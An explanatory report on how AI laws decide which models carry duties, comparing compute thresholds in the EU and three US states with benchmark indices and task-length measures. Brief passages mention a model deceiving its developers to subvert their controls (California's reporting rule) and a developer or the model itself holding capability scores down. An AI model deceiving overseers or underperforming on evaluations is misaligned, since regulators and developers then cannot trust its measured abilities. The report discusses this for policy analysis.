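# General Capability Indices and Hazard-Specific Triggers in AI Regulation

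## What a capability trigger does and why compute thresholds led to it

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence have so far applied their heaviest duties to a small number of systems. A company that trains a very large language model may have to publish a safety plan, assess the model for dangerous abilities and report accidents to a public office, while a company that sells a spam filter has none of these duties. To distinguish between such systems, the law needs a trigger, which is a condition that brings a system under a duty or a limit once it is met.

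A legislator can base a trigger on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. This is a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A trigger can also use a general capability index, which combines results from many tasks or tests into one number meant to express a model's overall ability. A hazard-specific trigger covers one kind of serious harm, and a model meets it by showing, for example, that it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The frontier AI laws that Europe and three American states have passed rely mainly on compute thresholds. Much of the interest in measuring ability comes from problems with those thresholds.

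### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has a measure, a threshold, someone who measures, a time for measuring, and a legal consequence. The measure is the quantity or finding the law relies on. For a capability trigger, it is usually a result on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare models. The threshold is the value of the measure at which the trigger is met. It can be a number, or a description such as "expert-level assistance" that someone has to judge whether a model meets.

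A capability score depends on the tester's skill and effort far more than a calculation of training compute does, because the tester has to choose the prompts, tools, computing power and extra tuning used to bring out what a model can do. This process is called elicitation. A tester who is careless or would prefer a low score gets less out of the same model, and the difference can be large. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

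Measurement can take place before training, before release, or at intervals after release. An ability test needs a finished or partly trained model, so ability can only be forecast before training. The legal consequence can range from a notice to a regulator to a ban on release, and it determines how much error is acceptable. Many false positives (harmless systems caught by the trigger) are acceptable if the consequence is only some paperwork, but under a ban each one keeps a harmless product off the market. Moving the threshold to reduce false positives increases false negatives (dangerous systems missed), and vice versa, so legislators need a better measure to reduce both.

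### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a system can do when a competent tester tries to bring it out. Propensity is what the system tends to do in use, including what it does unasked. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. A model that can write a working attack on a hospital's network has that capability even if nobody ever uses it. Whether it complies with a criminal's request is a matter of propensity. The risk depends on both, as well as on who has access to the model and how well the hospital defends itself, so two models with equal capability scores can carry quite different risks.

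Current law rarely addresses propensity, and mostly does so after the behavior has occurred. California, for instance, requires developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

Older industries regulate risk directly. Koessler and her co-authors give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A similar rule for AI might forbid a system from raising the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. Such a rule makes explicit how much danger society will accept. But someone has to estimate the number, and for AI those estimates are still very unreliable. A company that needs a low estimate to release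 its system also has a reason to produce one.

They advise using the risk threshold indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides what level of risk is too much. It then builds a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm, and works out at which ability the risk would pass that level. That ability becomes the capability threshold, which determines day to day when extra safeguards are due. On this account, a capability trigger is a stand-in for risk, chosen because people can test it. Compute is a stand-in for capability, so it is one step further from risk.

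### The compute lines now in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which are assessed against their own criteria, or if the European Commission designates it. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) restate the trigger in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest this presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and this period can begin while training is still being planned, because developers allocate computing power for large runs well in advance, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

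The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amending act had entered into force on 27 July, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that it did not roll back anything that already applied.

The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", meaning broadly trained, general models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York and Illinois have copied the figure, though neither statute is in force yet. Governor Hochul signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk. Illinois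 followed on 6 July, with the same starting date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. In late October, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, listed only these three states in its survey of the field, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Compute line | Further test | Status, 5 December 2026 | Main consequence |
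|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, open to rebuttal | Commission may also designate models | In force and enforceable | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force | Transparency reports and incident reports; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
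| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | From 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | From 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, plus a yearly independent audit |

The Illinois duties take effect in stages, with the safety framework and the audit both starting in 2028 under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All of these state thresholds may also be temporary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a stated aim in Washington to pass one national law that would displace them.

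The 10^26 figure dates back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler describe high uncertainty about the risk from models at any given amount of compute, so any threshold is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, and the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 is not evidence of a disagreement about where danger begins.

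### Why legislators counted operations

The operations in a training run are easy to count. Heim and Koessler use the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At that rate, reaching the European threshold would take roughly 1,000 such chips running for a year, and reaching the American threshold would take roughly 10,000. Nobody crosses either threshold by accident, and the actual number of chips needed is higher because real training runs fall short of a chip's top speed.

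A developer knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's methods. Compute also costs money, so a threshold spares small firms. Training compute loosely tracks ability, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used in training and the errors a model makes, and fewer errors tend to go with more ability. Heim and Koessler argue that this makes a threshold hard to evade, since a developer who trains with less compute will usually end up with a weaker model.

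California has written several of these advantages into law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Compute thresholds do well on all three criteria and capability tests do rather badly, so a proposal to use a capability test in California starts at a disadvantage regardless of how well the test detects danger.

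### How a fixed line loses its grip

As developers find better algorithms and training data, the same ability takes less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the required compute falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If an ability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, after t years it takes C / g^t FLOP.

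Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above both the European and the Californian thresholds. With g at 10, a developer could reproduce the ability after one year with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the Californian threshold, and after two years with 5 × 10^24, which is also below the European one. After three years it would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The number of A100 chips needed, running at full capacity for a year, would fall from about 50,000 to about 50 over those three years. These times depend heavily on g, which is uncertain. If g is 2, the compute needed stays above the Californian threshold for a little over two years and above the European threshold for more than five. If g is 50, it falls below the Californian threshold in five months and the European threshold in twelve.

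Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The top figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fitted a separate trend for each level of ability and took a weighted average; the median of those trends was 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a direct estimate of 2 to 400, with a median near 10, but describes its method as quite unreliable. These calculations also usually use benchmark scores to judge what counts as the same ability, so the case against compute thresholds shares some of the weaknesses of relying on test scores. If developers have been tuning their models to the benchmarks, the estimates overstate how fast compute thresholds are becoming outdated.

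*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network and found that its advantage grew with the size of the training run. According to Epoch AI's summary, the advantage was about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most gains behave like this, small developers benefit less from new methods than large ones do, and dangerous abilities would become achievable below a fixed compute threshold more slowly than the averages suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23, so it seems unwise to rely heavily on this result.

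The compute needed for a given ability is falling, but according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Fixed compute thresholds therefore attract opposite complaints. The technology lobby group CCIA called the European threshold "outdated" and wanted it raised, Euronews (2025) reported. *The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower their thresholds, and that the whole approach fails once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047, a failed Californian predecessor of SB 53, worried that a fixed threshold would both capture routine models and miss small, efficient ones.

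The case for lowering a compute threshold over time and the case for raising it can both be right, because they concern different dangers. If an ability is dangerous no matter who has it or when, the threshold should fall as developing that ability takes less compute. The threshold should rise if the danger comes from models more advanced than society has learned to defend against, because models that were once at the frontier become routine. Heim and Koessler list reasons for moving the threshold each way and conclude that the right direction is not obvious.

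Developers have also changed how they divide compute among the stages of training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data. They reasoned that later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew for a general model. The American states instead include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That looks like the better choice now that reinforcement learning has become central to training models that reason at length. But developers publish little about how much compute this stage takes, so the total is harder for outsiders to check than it used to be.

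None of these laws counts inference, the computing done each time somebody uses the model. A model can solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, with no change in its training total. Inference is expensive because the cost recurs with every use, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of reaching a given level of ability this way also falls quickly.

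In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities using 3 percent of the training compute. An earlier bill in the New York State Senate explicitly covered distilled models, but the definition in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause. The same amendment also replaced compute with revenue in the definition of a "large" developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

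### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede most of this, but argue that critics expect too much of compute, which should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers of those models should have to notify the regulator and test the models' abilities, and the results should determine which safeguards they must adopt. Precautionary safeguards can also start at the compute threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think ability tests cannot replace compute as the filter because they are too hard to run and come too late.

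This approach handles false positives well. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the line has to do some testing and file a report, after which the heavier duties no longer apply. The approach does much less about false negatives, since a dangerous model below the line never reaches the second stage. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to loosen gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. That is reasonable if the change is twofold a year, but if it is tenfold, a legislature that revisits its threshold every few years will be late. California's legislators seem to have seen the problem. They wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may in future build models that pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

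Existing law has a rough version of the second stage. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could be catastrophic. A legislator who wants to write the capability threshold into the law has to choose between an overall index and tests for particular hazards, or find a way to layer them. The choice depends first on whether high scores reliably go with the ability to do serious harm, and low scores with its absence. It also depends on coverage, especially of narrow specialist systems, which are strong in one domain and may be impossible to score in others. The legislator also has to consider whether a developer, or possibly the model itself, could hold a score down, and whether a threshold written this year will still identify the same ability after the tests have changed.

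## Composite benchmark indices as triggers

European law leaves room for a general capability index, though nobody has yet set a threshold score for one. The legal test in *Article 51*, in the consolidated text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, is whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and the article lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding this. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Exceeding the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has them.

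This makes the threshold frontier-relative, meaning that it moves as the best models improve. A model can drop out of the class without changing, because better ones have appeared. The definition doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", or what they must be advanced at. Any method for settling this must also meet a demanding standard in the preamble. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the systemic risk that comes with them. Even an index that ranked models perfectly by capability would fall short if capability didn't predict risk well.

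### No official method yet

The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks to the law through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but the Commission does not appear to have done so. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), written for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that an internal Commission document had "de-prioritized" the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), the document did list a review of the compute threshold as a priority, and "de-prioritised" might not rule out adoption in 2026. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to changing the compute threshold, although observers expected tens of models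 to pass it within months.

The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10^25 figure but no benchmark. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the service has since updated, the Commission had not, as of October, asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models.

Benchmark results can still matter case by case, when a provider contests the compute presumption or the Commission designates a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a successful challenge ends the extra duties once the Commission informs the provider, while after a failed one they apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The Commission lists capability evaluations among the criteria for designation. Both decisions involve comparing a model with the frontier, and with tens of models crossing the threshold, the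 Commission would presumably want to make that comparison the same way each time.

### The Joint Research Centre's index

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a candidate method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They were outside experts, so their proposal does not commit the Commission, and they did not address whether the index is a suitable tool for classifying models as systemic risks.

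The method uses principal component analysis, a standard way to compress several correlated measurements into fewer numbers. Suppose an analyst plots each model as a dot, with its mathematics score on one axis and its coding score on the other. Models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too, so the dots form a long, thin, upward-sloping cloud. The first principal component is the line through the cloud along which the dots spread out most. A model's position along that line is a single number that can stand in for both scores, though it omits how far the dot lies to either side of the line. The calculation is the same with four benchmarks, although the cloud then has four dimensions and can't be drawn.

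To build the index, the regulator starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. For each benchmark i it calculates the mean score m_i and the scale s_i, which measures how widely scores vary, and converts every score x_i into (x_i − m_i)/s_i. This standardising step stops a test with widely scattered results from dominating. The analysis then yields a loading p_i for each benchmark, which gives the direction of the line, and a model's index value is:

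Index = Σ p_i × (x_i − m_i) / s_i

A model that scores exactly the average on every test gets zero. Once the regulator has fixed the means, scales and loadings, it can fold them into one coefficient per benchmark and a constant. Hobbhahn and colleagues did this with scores from 33 models on four tests:

Index = 2.60 K + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

Each score is a fraction between 0 and 1. K is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge with ten options per question. G is the score on GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour. M is the score on MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, and H is the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

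GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient because its scores vary least from model to model, and dividing by a small s_i makes the coefficient larger. The size of the coefficient does not reflect a judgment that GPQA-diamond matters most, since the four tests have nearly equal shares before that division (26, 25, 25 and 23 percent).

GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. Multiplying by the coefficients gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 = 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The published table has 0.993, and the small gap comes from rounding the coefficients. Hobbhahn and colleagues then used GPT-4o as the reference model, a choice they called arbitrary, so that any model scoring about 0.99 or more would count as having high-impact capabilities. These are ten of the 33 results:

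| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| o1-preview | 0.813 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.951 | 2.792 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o (reference model) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.993 |
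| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 | −1.752 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, including GPT-4o itself. Mistral Large misses it by 0.05 and would reach it with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond.

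Some of the data are wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked 31st because it repeatedly reached its token limit before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures. They do not comment on Llama 2 7B, a small early model listed at 73 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly ahead of o1-preview. That score is almost certainly either a measurement error or one of the few missing entries they filled in by statistical estimate. A faulty row distorts other models' scores as well as that model's own, because the means, scales and loadings are all calculated from the same table. If a regulator had relied on the DeepSeek-R1 figure, the developer would have been exempt from the duties because of a faulty test setup.

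### How much the single number keeps

The first component accounts for 69 percent of the variance in the standardised scores, the second for 18 percent and the third for 6. The index uses only the first, so it leaves out nearly a third of the variation among models on these four tests. Part of that is noise and bad data, and part is real differences in what the models are good at. In the earlier research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that introduced the method, three components covered about 97 percent of the variance, compared with about 93 percent here. None of these percentages concerns dangerous abilities, since no test in the example measures one.

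Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data in several ways and measured how much the ranking changed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores gave a tau of 0.966, which means about 9 of the 528 pairs among the 33 models swapped places. Noise of 5 points gave 0.913, or about 23 swapped pairs. The document gives two different values for noise of 10 points, 0.72 and 0.82. Leaving out any one benchmark gave between 0.913 and 0.932, and keeping only two benchmarks gave between 0.80 and 0.88. Removing models changed the ranking less. Tau averaged 0.978 with 20 of the 33 models removed, and 0.81 even with 30 removed.

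Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. That seems fair for the ranking as a whole. A trigger needs more precision, because only the comparison with the reference model has legal effect, and several models score close to it. If each test result has an independent error of 2.5 points, the coefficients imply a typical error of 0.13 in the index. That is two and a half times the distance between Mistral Large and the reference model, GPT-4o, so even the mildest noise in the tests could determine whether Mistral has the duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues think ordinary differences in prompting would cause less noise than this, and averaging repeated runs would reduce it. Even so, it looks safer for the regulator to retest models that fall within a margin around the threshold than to rely on a cut-off alone.

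### From worked example to working rule

The full proposal has six benchmarks. The extra two, subsets of SWE-Bench Verified and MLE-Bench, test models working as agents on software and machine-learning engineering. Without such tasks, the basket would leave out much of what people now use models for. Hobbhahn and colleagues would admit a benchmark only if the field generally accepts it, it broadens the basket, and developers can obtain and run it. As a rule of thumb, they consider a test too demanding if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. They would remove a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. They suspected that HumanEval had already stopped separating frontier models by May 2025.

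They would also have the regulator prescribe how to run each test. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would reason step by step without worked examples, and the tester would average three runs for three of the four. For the agent tests, they ask only for basic tools to run commands and edit code, because they argue that the index depends on relative differences between models, not the most each can do. That is reasonable for ranking, but as the DeepSeek-R1 case showed, one standard setup does not suit every model equally.

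The proposal tests models in stages so that weaker ones don't have to take the whole battery. The cut-offs are only illustrative. A model scoring below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no more tests. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent respectively, and only those that passed would go on to the expensive agent tests and the overall score. The stages are stricter than the formula in one respect, because a model with 64 percent on MMLU-Pro would be screened out even if its mathematics were excellent, while the formula's weighted sum would let strong mathematics make up for patchy knowledge.

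A regulator that wants a rule the public can follow could use a simplified version, which rescales each benchmark score to between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights come either from the component analysis or from the regulator's own view of what matters. In the example, the analysis gives each test a weight of almost exactly a quarter, so an unweighted average would give nearly the same result.

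### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, with every model tested on every benchmark. Actual results have gaps because developers report different tests and people rarely run old models on new ones. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index (ECI) to handle these gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the underlying method. Google DeepMind paid for the research and employs two of the five researchers. A regulator might want to consider this before adopting the method, since the company would be subject to any trigger based on it.

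The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. A steep slope means that the tasks are similar in difficulty, so scores jump from low to high over a narrow range of ability. The slope is shallower when the tasks range from easy to hard.

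The researchers fixed the scale by giving an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 percent, a rather small difference. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score about 3 and 65 percent.

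Two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale even if no model was tested on both, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an early model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a later model on the medium benchmark and a hard one. The medium benchmark shows how far apart the two models are in ability. The early model's score on the easy benchmark and the later model's score on the hard one then show how far apart those benchmarks are in difficulty. A computer does this for all the data at once by searching for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The dataset contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and excluded models with three or fewer results. A connection based on a handful of shared models is weaker than one based on dozens.

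The units are arbitrary. For the public index, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, much as two fixed points define a temperature scale. The scale has no maximum, and equal gaps anywhere on it are meant to represent equal improvements.

On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 led at the end of 2025 with 2.65, followed by o3 and Grok 4 at 2.51. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26 and GPT-4o scored 1.77. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is about four months of progress at the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, GPT-4o, the reference model in the Joint Research Centre example, was more than a year and a half behind GPT-5 and would be hard to describe as one of the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues had themselves suggested that by July 2025 o1 or Claude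 Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice.

The error bars on individual models show how far a model's estimated ability can move before the overall misfit grows by 5 percent. They indicate how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but they don't give the probability that the model is above a given threshold, which a regulator would need to defend a borderline decision. The newest and hardest benchmarks should be the most useful for distinguishing the frontier models a trigger is meant to cover, but their difficulty estimates are the least certain and probably too high, because few models have scored well on these benchmarks yet.

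The paper acknowledges that one number cannot cleanly capture a model's abilities. Its predicted scores fit the real ones fairly well, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But Anthropic's Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber abilities, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its field.

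### What the regulator has to choose

The two constructions would work quite differently in a rule:

| | Joint Research Centre index | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Results needed | Every test for every model, with a few gaps estimated | At least four benchmarks per model, from a large pool |
| Link between score and ability | A straight line | An S-shaped curve, fitted separately for each test |
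| Pull of a test on the result | The same for every model | Strongest for models that score near 50 percent |
| Test conditions | One prescribed setup | Epoch's own runs mixed with outside results |
| Fixed points of the scale | Average and spread of the models in the table | Two named models |
| Working out a new model's score | Put its results into the formula | Fit its ability to the estimated curves |

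A developer could check its own position under the Joint Research Centre formula with a pocket calculator, which is an advantage in a legal rule. The ECI handles missing results and tests of very different difficulty far better. Its curves flatten at both ends, so a test on which a model scores 95 percent has only about a fifth of the influence on that model's estimated ability that it would have if the model scored 50 percent. Easy tests therefore count for less as models improve, whereas under the Joint Research Centre's linear formula they keep their full weight until someone removes them.

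Under either construction, the regulator still has to decide which tests to include. Since companies specialize, the choice affects who carries the duties. More coding tests would tend to raise Anthropic's models relative to Google's, and more tests with images would tend to do the reverse. The choice also determines what the law means by capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues say the tests should measure "capabilities that we care about", but statistics cannot determine which capabilities those are. Their limits on cost favor short tests over long projects, although the most worrying abilities may well show up in long projects.

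Principal component analysis can set an index's weights, but it favors tests on which current models' scores rise and fall together. A test of an unusual ability that varies independently of the rest gets little weight, even if that ability is the one the legislator fears. An authority that sets the weights itself avoids this problem but has to defend its choices, and small changes can alter the ranking. On a plain average of the four tests, GPT-4o scores 63.8 percent and Mistral Large 63.5. If the weight on mathematics rises from 25 to 29 percent and the other three tests split the rest equally, Mistral Large comes out ahead.

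The choice of reference model has the most direct effect on who is covered. With o1-preview as the reference, two of the 33 models in the example meet the trigger. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it is six, with GPT-4o nine and with GPT-4o mini eleven. Mistral Large falls between the last two, so the choice between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both OpenAI models, decides whether Mistral, a French company, has to comply. European governments would notice this. MLex reported in July 2025 that France and Germany had already pressed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

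Hobbhahn and colleagues would place the threshold between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. They leave it to the enforcement authority to decide first which models belong to the group, on legal, policy and risk grounds. A legislator using the ECI would also have to choose where to set the threshold. It could require a score of 150, or a score within ten points of the current leader, and nothing in the data favors one rule over the other. A legislator that wants a fixed level would do better to name GPT-5 in the text than to write the number 150, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive and may revisit the two models that anchor the scale.

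## Task length as a trigger and its link to autonomy

A threshold of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to anyone who hasn't studied the index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses ability in hours of human work instead. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. A legislator could set the threshold at 40 hours, about a working week, which most people would roughly understand.

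The hours in a 40-hour time horizon describe how hard the task is, but they might be mistaken for how long a model works alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

### From human working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, took people 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

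To time the tasks, the researchers recruited professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years of experience. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks without human attempts, the researchers estimated the length.

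They then ran each model about eight times on every task, using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and shows it the results of its actions. Each run counted as a success or a failure. The last step was to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50 percent. Epoch infers a test's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it.

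Suppose a model has these results:

| Human time for the task | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each time the task becomes four times longer, the odds fall to a third, so β is log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79. The odds are even at 4 hours, so that is the 50 percent time horizon. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the equation gives at about 42 minutes. Real results don't fit the equation exactly, so a computer searches for the h and β that best match them.

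The gap in this invented example is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Even at the 50 percent horizon, a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

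The curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This matters more for a frontier-relative threshold than for a fixed one, because a rule that covers any model within a factor of two of the leader's time horizon would cover a wider range of ability in some years than in others.

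### Current values

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. From 2019 to early 2025, time horizons had doubled about every seven months.

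If the current pace holds, the best public model will pass 40 hours, a week of human work, about two months after that report. It will reach 167 hours, a month of human work, nine or ten months after the report. Setting the threshold at a month instead of a week would therefore delay the trigger by only about seven months, and a legislature can easily take longer than that to pass a bill.

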